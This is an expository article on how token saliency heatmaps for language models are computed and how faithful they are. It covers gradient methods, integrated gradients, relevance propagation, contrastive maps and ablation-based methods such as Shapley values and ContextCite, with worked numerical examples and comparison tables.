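# Faithfulness and normalisation of token saliency heatmaps for language models

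## Token heatmaps and the meaning of faithfulness

A token heatmap is text in which the colour behind each word, or part of a word, shows how much it influenced a language model's output. Researchers and engineers use these heatmaps to look for the reasons behind a prediction. For example, if a model classifies a film review as "positive" and the word "fantastic" has the deepest colour, the reader concludes that the model relied on "fantastic". The heatmap is faithful to the extent that this conclusion is true. Judging its faithfulness requires some knowledge of how the colours are determined, starting with what a language model computes.

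### From tokens to probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splits into 27 tokens. The model turns each input token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. It then outputs one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

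Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of fifty tokens therefore takes fifty predictions, and strictly speaking each has its own heatmap.

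Next-token prediction can also classify reviews by sentiment. The user adds words such as "The sentiment of this sentence is:" after a review and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next token.

Many heatmaps also depend on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. If raising one number in the embedding of "fantastic" by 0.01 raises the logit of "positive" by 0.03, the gradient for that number is 3. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number in every embedding, so gradients take little compute. They are also local, meaning they describe the effect of a tiny change to the input, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the word.

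### From output to colour

Making a token heatmap for a prediction takes five steps: choose the output to explain, score the input, reduce the scores to one number per token, normalise these numbers, and map them to colours. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for an open-source library used to explain neural networks, applies all five to the review "It was a fantastic performance !", which its model classifies as positive with a probability of 0.96. The model is a small sentiment classifier with a single output, not a language model, but the steps are the same.

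It is easy to overlook which output a heatmap explains. The tutorial's code prints the probability, 0.96, but explains the corresponding logit, about 3.2. In a language model the difference can matter a good deal, because softmax makes each token's probability depend on the logits of all the others. In the earlier four-word vocabulary, if the logit of "the" dropped from 0.9 to −0.5, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.59 even though its own logit had not changed. A map that explains the probability can therefore give credit to an input token that only lowered the logit of a competing word.

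Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images typical of a class for an image classifier. They maximised the raw class score rather than the probability, because a procedure can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Researchers have not since settled on one choice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list both logits and probabilities as common targets. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the logit for gradient-based methods and the probability for a method that erases words. That study explained the word that actually came next in a story its participants had heard, whether or not the model favoured that word.

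The tutorial then scores the tokens with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real review. The baseline here is an "empty" review made of padding tokens. Other methods use only the gradient at the real review, or delete a word and record the change.

Gradient methods produce a score for every number in an embedding, so a single word may have a hundred scores or several thousand, which must be combined into one. The tutorial adds them up, which preserves the sign, so a word that pushed towards "positive" ends above zero and a word that pushed against it ends below. Ferrando and colleagues describe another common choice, which is to use the length of the gradient vector. Lengths are never negative, so a word that helped the prediction and a word that hurt it can look alike.

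The tutorial normalises each review's scores by dividing them by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. In an example with made-up scores for the six tokens, the norm is 1.34.

| Token | Attribution score | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| a | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| fantastic | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| performance | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| ! | 0.3 | 0.22 |

The last step assigns colours, usually one hue for scores above zero and another for scores below, with stronger colour for scores further from zero. "Fantastic" is dark, "performance" and the exclamation mark are paler, and the rest is almost white. A review whose scores were all ten times smaller would have the same colours, because dividing by the review's own norm keeps the proportions between its scores and discards their overall size.

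### Looking right and being right

Most people would accept that map at a glance because they know enough about English and film reviews to see that "fantastic" made the review positive. But they don't yet know anything about the model.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the most dangerous kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation, and believes it shows how the model reached the prediction.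 An absurd explanation would at least make the judge wary.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heatmap that would help users without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task, because the sensible-looking maps show them which answers are right, yet no map has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness by asking people to grade the maps or by comparing the maps with words that people have marked as important. A model can be wrong, or right for a bad reason, and a faithful map of such a prediction ought to look strange.

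For a less contrived example, suppose the film review is given to a classifier that has learned from its training data to treat exclamation marks as a sign of a positive review, and whose output adjectives hardly affect. A map with "fantastic" in the darkest colour would look right to almost everyone but would be wrong. Two kinds of experiment could expose the error. Ablation means removing or blanking a token, or a value inside the model, to see how the output changes. Here, removing the exclamation mark would lower the logit. A counterfactual input is a natural text that differs from the original in chosen places, such as "It was a dreadful performance !", which this classifier would still call positive.

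*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) contains an early example of an unfaithful map. The researchers trained several networks on film reviews and drew gradient maps for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For the simplest network, the map emphasised only the second clause and assigned no importance to "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, despite its low scores. Li and colleagues attributed the failure to the gradient, which is only a rough linear approximation to a highly non-linear network.

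It probably helped that this map looked wrong, with all the colour on "the plot is interesting" despite a very negative verdict. If the same method had highlighted "hate" for no good reason, nobody would have had cause to run the clauses separately.

### Faithfulness in degrees

If faithfulness means agreement with the model's actual process, we need to define that process and decide when a map agrees with it. The field has no standard way to do either. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on one or more of three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is at fault. The second is that when a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, the explanations should also be similar. The third, which heatmaps need, is that some parts of the input matter more than others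 and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not vouch for this third assumption, and it can fail. In "not bad", the meaning depends on the two words in combination, which a map with one number per token cannot show.

Jacovi and Goldberg go on to argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is an approximation, so there will always be inputs on which it fails to match the model, and a determined critic can find one for any method. Much of the literature up to 2020 had done this, and they expected more of it, since in their view a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. Users need to know whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose. That may vary by model, by task and even between groups of inputs within a task. For example, a method may be faithful enough for classifying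 the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

This makes the standard more useful but also harder to apply. A counterexample like the sentence about the interesting plot now shows only that gradient maps fail for one network and one kind of sentence. Similarly, good results on short reviews are weak evidence of how well the maps work for a chat model with a prompt of several pages. The paper left others to work out how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

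### Origins and present uses

Heatmaps for text borrowed from work on images. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues coloured each pixel of a photograph by the size of the gradient of the class score, and noted a similar technique from 2010. The maps of the "interesting plot" sentence applied the idea to words two years later. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, instead scored a word by how much worse the model did without it. Some words got negative scores because the model did better without them, as with "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Other researchers coloured text by attention, the weights with which a model mixes information from different tokens, or by the activation of a single neuron, as in a red and blue example in the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). Today people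 use attribution mostly for debugging and for finding bias. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course unit on the subject, gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and suggests checking whether "cabinets" has the high score. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe word-level explanations of fake-news detectors and of classifiers for the sentiment of tweets, and Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* shows how to trace a chat model's generated text back to its prompt.

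Researchers disagree about how far to trust token heatmaps. Some hold that a prediction can be divided among its tokens, provided the method of division obeys sensible rules. Others hold that researchers can learn a token's influence only by changing the input and observing what the model does. The most sceptical view is that people should not trust maps computed after training, at least where the stakes are high, and should build models they can understand from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. The disagreement depends on some fairly concrete questions. One is whether rescaling each text by its own scores hides differences that a reader needs to see. Another is whether deleting tokens measures faithfulness or mostly the model's reaction to broken text unlike anything in its training, and whether natural rewrites avoid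 that problem. In some models, experimenters know beforehand which tokens matter, so they can check whether the map highlights them.

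## The view that a prediction can be divided among its tokens

Supporters of attribution scores argue that anyone with a language model's weights can trace a logit back through the model's arithmetic and divide it among the input tokens, much as economists divide the cost of a shared project among its users. One attraction is speed, since one backward pass covers every token, whereas methods that remove tokens must run the model again for each removal. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example on a workstation graphics card in which the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the prediction took 0.069 seconds. The other attraction is that the scores from some methods add up to the output. If a logit is 3.2 and "fantastic" scores 1.6, the reader can say that the word supplied half of it.

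### Gradient scores and flat regions

Let F be the output to explain, xᵢ the embedding of token i, and ∇ᵢF the gradient of F for that embedding, which has one entry for each number in xᵢ. The gradient norm adds up the absolute sizes of the entries. Gradient times input first multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding, which keeps the sign:

gradient norm of token i = ‖∇ᵢF‖₁

gradient times input of token i = ∇ᵢF · xᵢ

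For an embedding of just two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, with gradients of 3 and 1, the gradient norm is 4 and gradient times input is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. (Activation times influence is the same product for a unit inside the model.)

In a linear model, gradient times input is exact. Each token's score is its values times their weights, and the scores sum to the output, apart from any constant term. Language models are far from linear, and Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods explain the derivatives of the output rather than the output itself.

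Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly this can go wrong with a one-variable function:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar could happen in a film review with so many positive words that the classifier's output is already at its maximum, and a small change to any one of them has no effect.

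### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is integrated gradients, the method that scored the film review in Captum's tutorial. With a baseline x′ and a real input x, the score of each number i in the input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the first factor is the distance the input moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

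Integrated gradients scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′) because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property is known as completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, so the method takes more computation than one backward pass, but the number of calculations does not grow with the number of tokens.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms because they distrusted experiments. When the model's output score falls after someone blanks out part of an input, the attribution may be right, the model may be misbehaving, or the damaged input may be unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of a test that told these apart, so they set out two requirements for any reasonable method. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero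 attribution score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attribution scores, however their internal calculations are arranged. Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the flat function shows, but integrated gradients meets both requirements.

### Relevance propagation in a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output one layer at a time. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance", hands it back to the units that fed into the logit, then to the units that fed into those, and so on down to the embeddings. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at each layer:

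logit = sum of relevance in the last layer = … = sum of relevance over the input embeddings

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, make this difficult. In attention, the model compares a position's "query" vector with each token's "key" vector, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to mix the tokens' "value" vectors. Between these steps, normalisation layers rescale each vector by a measure of its own size. Ali, Schnake and colleagues, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons that gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. They proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that relevance flows back only through the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted the map to show why the model attended to a token as well as what it took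 from it. Their method has a rule for each kind of operation:

1. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. In symbols, Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, where zⱼ is the unit's value and Wⱼᵢxᵢ is the part that came from input i. A tiny number added to zⱼ prevents division by zero.
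2. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged.
3. Where two numbers multiply, as attention weights and values do, each receives half.
4. In a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, input i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where the Rs on the right are the relevances of the outputs.
5. In a normalisation layer, the rule treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the layer linear.

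Adding up the relevance of all the numbers in an embedding then gives the token's score.

The token scores do not quite add up to the total. A linear layer usually adds a constant, or bias, which belongs to no input and takes a share of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that softmax has a hidden bias too, since N inputs of zero still produce N outputs of 1/N. When all the inputs are zero, rule 4 gives them no relevance and the bias absorbs everything. They count this relevance as preserved because they treat the bias as another unit, but it is missing from the token scores. According to *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 conference paper, existing versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, which keeps track of word order.

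All this takes about as much computation as a backward pass because, as Arras and colleagues proved, AttnLRP is gradient times input with a modified gradient. For a product ab, the program adds ½ab to a copy of ½ab that is treated as a constant. This leaves the value unchanged but halves the gradient, which implements rule 3. Their version ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software.

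In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the non-linear parts of the activation functions in several open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Each token then had its own matrix, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gave the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output. This division holds only for the exact input it was computed on, because changing a word changes every matrix. It therefore describes one calculation faithfully but does not predict what the model would do with a different text.

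### Decomposing vectors

Another family of methods relies on the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every attention block and feed-forward block adds its output. A word's logit is the product of the final vector and a fixed vector for that word, so it splits into a sum of contributions, one from each block. Each attention block's contribution splits again by token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method based on this decomposition.

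Dividing a prediction among tokens is difficult because after a few layers the vector at one position contains information from several tokens, and the method has to estimate how much came from each. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, two intermediate vectors contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". Half of the first and a quarter of the second come from the word "upon", so "upon" gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

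ALTI-Logit measures the feed-forward blocks' contributions to the logit but does not trace them back to tokens. The token scores therefore sum to the logit only when these contributions are added, and a token heatmap cannot show them.

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) describes other gaps in related methods. ALTI (the part of ALTI-Logit that estimates the mixing) and GlobEnc both estimate contributions for each layer and then multiply these estimates together. GlobEnc includes normalisation and all the residual connections but leaves out the feed-forward network. Most such methods also ignore the final part of the model, which turns vectors into a prediction, so they produce the same map for every class. DecompX carries the separate vectors through the feed-forward blocks by approximating the activation function, but its design suits models like BERT, an older type that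 reads text in both directions.

NormXLogit discards most of this machinery. It applies the model's output layer to each token's own final vector, as if the prediction were made from that token alone, and multiplies the resulting logit by the length of the token's original embedding. It needs no backward pass, does not trace how a token's information reached the position where the model makes its prediction, and produces scores with no fixed total. Abbasi and colleagues measured the model's loss of confidence after they removed high-scoring tokens. On BERT with film reviews, DecompX did best at 0.574, against 0.423 for NormXLogit and 0.367 for integrated gradients. On Llama 2, where DecompX was not available, NormXLogit scored 0.341 and integrated gradients scored 0.220, worse than the 0.256 for removing tokens at random.

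### Why this word rather than that one

Explaining the logit of the word a language model produced means answering a very broad question. To predict "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", a model has to settle on a verb, on the "-ing" form, on something dogs do and on something people want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary maps often give the highest score to the last token before the prediction. Here that is "from", which explains the grammar and little else. They proposed explaining why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of another, the foil:

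contrastive gradient times input of token i = ∇ᵢ(F_target − F_foil) · xᵢ

The map highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". Both maps are for the same prediction from the same model, so a map shown without its foil is easy to misread.

A difference between two logits is also more meaningful to divide than a single logit. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the value of a single logit is rather arbitrary. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the earlier four-word vocabulary, the logit of "all" was 0.3 higher than that of "the", so "all" was about 1.35 times as likely.

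Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps matched the grammatically relevant words better than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps sometimes did no better than random scores. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no map, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gains are small and measure usefulness rather than faithfulness.

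Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes widen the choice of target. They begin with the model's final vector y, and a matrix Jₜ that records how y responds to small changes in the embedding of token t. The score is the length ‖vᵀJₜ‖₂, where v is the direction in which the user wants to measure the response:

- Semantic Scope uses the output vector of one chosen word. This makes it the gradient norm of that word's logit, with a different way of measuring length.
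- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. A longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope suits cases with many acceptable next words. When Llama 3.2 translated "mondo" in Dante's *Inferno*, it strongly favoured "world", and any method could target that word. For a harder phrase, it spread its probability over several wordings, so choosing one of them to map would have been arbitrary. The scores from all three scopes are lengths, so they have no sign, and they do not add up to the output.

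### How the methods compare

Arras and colleagues compared five methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verb forms' logits, then checked how high the verb's subject ranked among the tokens. A method scores 1 for a sentence if the subject ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. The table gives the average scores.

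| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

On the two newer models, the methods that divide the logit did clearly better than the gradient methods, and gradient times input was barely distinguishable from chance. No method was best on every model. AttnLRP ranked first on Llama but third on GPT-2, and the gradient norm ranked first on BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the rankings differed between models with such similar components. The test also assumes that a model that predicts the right verb has used the subject to do so. This is plausible for sentences like these, although a model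 could sometimes get the answer from another word.

In the newer *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues send the output vector of the target word backwards through a linearised copy of the transformer. They tested the method on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, by blanking the highest-scoring tokens and, separately, everything else, then combining the results into one score. On question answering, their method scored 74.8, integrated gradients 61.6, gradient times input 29.2 and random scores 1.8. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, the figures were 30.2, 11.1, 1.7 and 1.5 in the same order. Their method took 129 seconds on the question-answering set, compared with about 5,400 for a method that changes the model's internal values one at a time. Averaging the model's attention weights, which does not divide the logit among tokens, scored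 72.4 on question answering, close to the best result.

Liu and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on whether it matters that scores add up. They blanked high-scoring tokens and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word, on six models and two datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, one of their Scope methods beat both integrated gradients and gradient times input by a statistically significant margin. On Llama-3.2-3B, with passages that require long-range context, blanking the tokens chosen by Fisher Scope lowered the log-probability by 1.17, compared with 1.12 for gradient times input, 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for random choice. Integrated gradients won one combination outright, translation with Gemma-3-4B. Fisher Scope obeys no sum rule and is computed without using the correct word, yet it was usually better at finding the tokens on which that word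 depended.

### One total, many divisions

A sum rule such as completeness is a weak constraint because it supplies only one equation, while a text of fifty tokens has fifty unknown scores. A map that assigns the whole logit to the first token and zero to the rest would satisfy it.

Sensible methods can also divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and values of 1 and 3. The output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the result. Shapley values, which average each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs, give each ½. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

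More axioms can narrow the choice of method. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles and have equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that each identify integrated gradients uniquely within a class of methods. These results are mathematically sound, but they don't show that the axioms describe how a particular language model works, and a user with different axioms would get a different map.

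The problem is worse for relevance propagation, because its scores can depend on the order in which a network computes the same result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24 and applying AttnLRP's rule, which splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, so the final scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. To test whether this matters beyond simple arithmetic, the researchers built two small attention networks that compute the same function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, whereas a method that depended only on the function would have reached 1.

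Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the model's actual steps might accept this, since the two networks take different steps. But a reader of a heatmap seems to have no reason to care where the brackets were.

The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gave x a score of 1. With a baseline of 1, where the function has already reached its maximum, integrated gradients gives x a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, and for images a black picture often works. Text has no obvious equivalent. An embedding of all zeros doesn't correspond to a word, and neither do the points on the line between it and a real word's embedding, so the method averages gradients over inputs the model never saw in training. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because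 a user who doesn't already know the right answer has no way to tune the baseline.

LRP has no explicit baseline, but its treatment of normalisation and softmax requires similar choices. Suppose a simplified normalisation layer divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and we want to divide the 0.6 between the 3 and the 4. If we hold the length constant, as LRP does, the 3 gets 0.6 and the 4 gets nothing. If we let the length vary and use gradient times input, the 3 gets 0.384 and the 4 gets −0.384, because increasing the 4 would shrink the 0.6. These shares sum to zero because doubling both inputs would leave the output unchanged. Holding the length constant preserves the total of 0.6 but ignores the 4's effect on it.

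Softmax causes problems for a related reason, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. AttnLRP's rule relies on the gradient at the current input. You et al. explain that this gradient can fail to reflect how much the output would change if one of the scores entering the softmax were removed, when those scores are large but nearly equal.

These approximations also affect the total. Jantsch and colleagues, who use a similar rule for softmax, measured how far the sum of the token scores was from the target logit on 200 examples. On their normalised measure, where 0 is a perfect match, their own method had an error of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient. They estimate that softmax loses about 2.3% per layer, which would account for nearly the whole gap over the model's 32 layers. A reader who treats one of these scores as a fixed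 share of the logit is therefore likely to be wrong, even if the method ranks tokens well.

You et al. also compared the scores with the effect of leaving out each token in turn. For BERT on short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for the older version of LRP that holds attention weights constant, and −0.05 for integrated gradients. When they removed tokens cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than the older version, at 0.83 against 0.79. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends on how one changes the input.

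## The view that influence must be measured by changing the input

Methods that divide a logit among tokens often disagree. Other researchers use a more practical definition, in which a token influenced the output if changing the token changes the output. To test whether "fantastic" made a model classify a film review as positive, they remove the word, run the model again and compare the results. On this view, gradients, relevance scores and attention weights only estimate the result of this experiment.

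One argument for this definition is that its scores are easy to check. If removing a sentence lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3, the sentence scores 3, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can repeat the measurement. The scores also depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same map, which was not true of AttnLRP. And researchers who divide logits, such as Jantsch and colleagues, already use this experiment to rank their methods, so it seems odd not to draw the map from it as well.

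An experiment can also show that a plausible guess is wrong. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) hid strings of characters in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini, a small language model, refuse to summarise them. When the model refused to summarise an article on Tupper Lake, New York, the highest score went to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the hidden string, which most people would have blamed. The model refused even without the string.

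### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest method is leave-one-out. If f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S remain, then

leave-one-out score of token i = f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except i)

A text of fifty tokens takes 51 runs of the model. The main weakness of the method is redundancy. Suppose a review contains both "fantastic" and "superb", and either word alone is enough to make the classifier's output positive. A toy version is

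y = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where each x is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. With both words present, y is 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, so both get a leave-one-out score of 0.

Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of tokens. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time. If "fantastic" comes first, it raises y from 0 to 1 and "superb" then adds nothing. In the other order, "superb" gets all the credit. The average over the two orders is 0.5 each. For n tokens, the general formula is

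φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of tokens that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Removing both words lowers y from 1 to 0, but the leave-one-out map would colour neither, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored both. The Shapley map would show both words in the same medium colour. Its reader would correctly conclude that both matter, but would probably also expect the output to halve if one were removed, when it would not change. Comparing three functions, each with both words present, shows why a reader of the Shapley map could make this mistake.

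| Function | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either word is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2: each word supplies half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ × x₂: both words are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing a word affects the three functions very differently, but their Shapley maps are identical. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the functions, but add up to the output only for the second. A user who suspects redundancy would therefore do better to look at both the Shapley and leave-one-out maps, or to remove the two words together.

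Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main theoretical argument for Shapley values. They considered all methods that give each feature a score and add up the scores, and set three requirements. The total must match the model's output, and a feature that is absent from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. But the theorem assumes a rule for what the model sees when a feature is absent, and for text that rule is one of the hardest choices.

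The other difficulty is that exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of tokens. This takes 64 runs for the six-token review "It was a fantastic performance !" and about 10¹⁵ for a text of fifty tokens.

### Regression on random ablations

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces the cost by turning the calculation into a regression. It removes various sets of tokens, records the outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts each output from which tokens were present. The coefficients are the attribution scores. They equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every subset and gives a subset with k of the n tokens the weight

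(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. For ten tokens, a text with one token missing has a weight of 0.1 and a text with five missing has a weight of 0.0014. In practice the user samples a limited number of subsets and gets estimates.

ContextCite applies a simpler regression to language models that answer questions about a document. It usually scores sentences:

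1. Remove each sentence of the document with a probability of ½, and repeat this to get 32 or more shortened documents.
2. For each one, compute the probability *p* that the model would produce its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
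4. Use the coefficients as scores.

The penalty is why 32 runs can be enough for a document with 98 sentences, as in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the answer depends on, which is usually small, and only with the logarithm of the document's length. Leave-one-out is by definition the best way to find the single most influential sentence, but it needs one run per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of the test sets had 166 sentences on average.

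Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the probability of the answer fell after they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally did better on both measures than the gradient norm, average attention and a measure of similarity between sentence and answer. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs. These tests use the same kind of removal that produced the scores, so they show that a linear model predicts the effects of deletions well. They don't establish that deletions reveal how the model treats ordinary text, since a document with half its sentences missing may be out of distribution.

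Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear model breaks down when many sentences contain the same information, and the toy function shows that it can. Suppose ten sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough to produce the output. A random removal deletes all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average, so the output will probably not change in any of 32 runs, and all ten sentences will score zero. Even with every possible subset, an unpenalised regression would give each sentence about 0.002, whereas its Shapley value is 0.1. Users can test for poor predictions by keeping a few shortened documents out of the regression and checking how well the scores predict the output for them. This check would miss the ten-sentence case unless a held-out document happened to lack all ten.

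A low score can also be correct for text that states the answer. If the model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the text that caused an answer from the text that supports it. A reader who wants a citation needs supporting text, which a faithful heatmap may leave uncoloured.

### What to remove and what to put in its place

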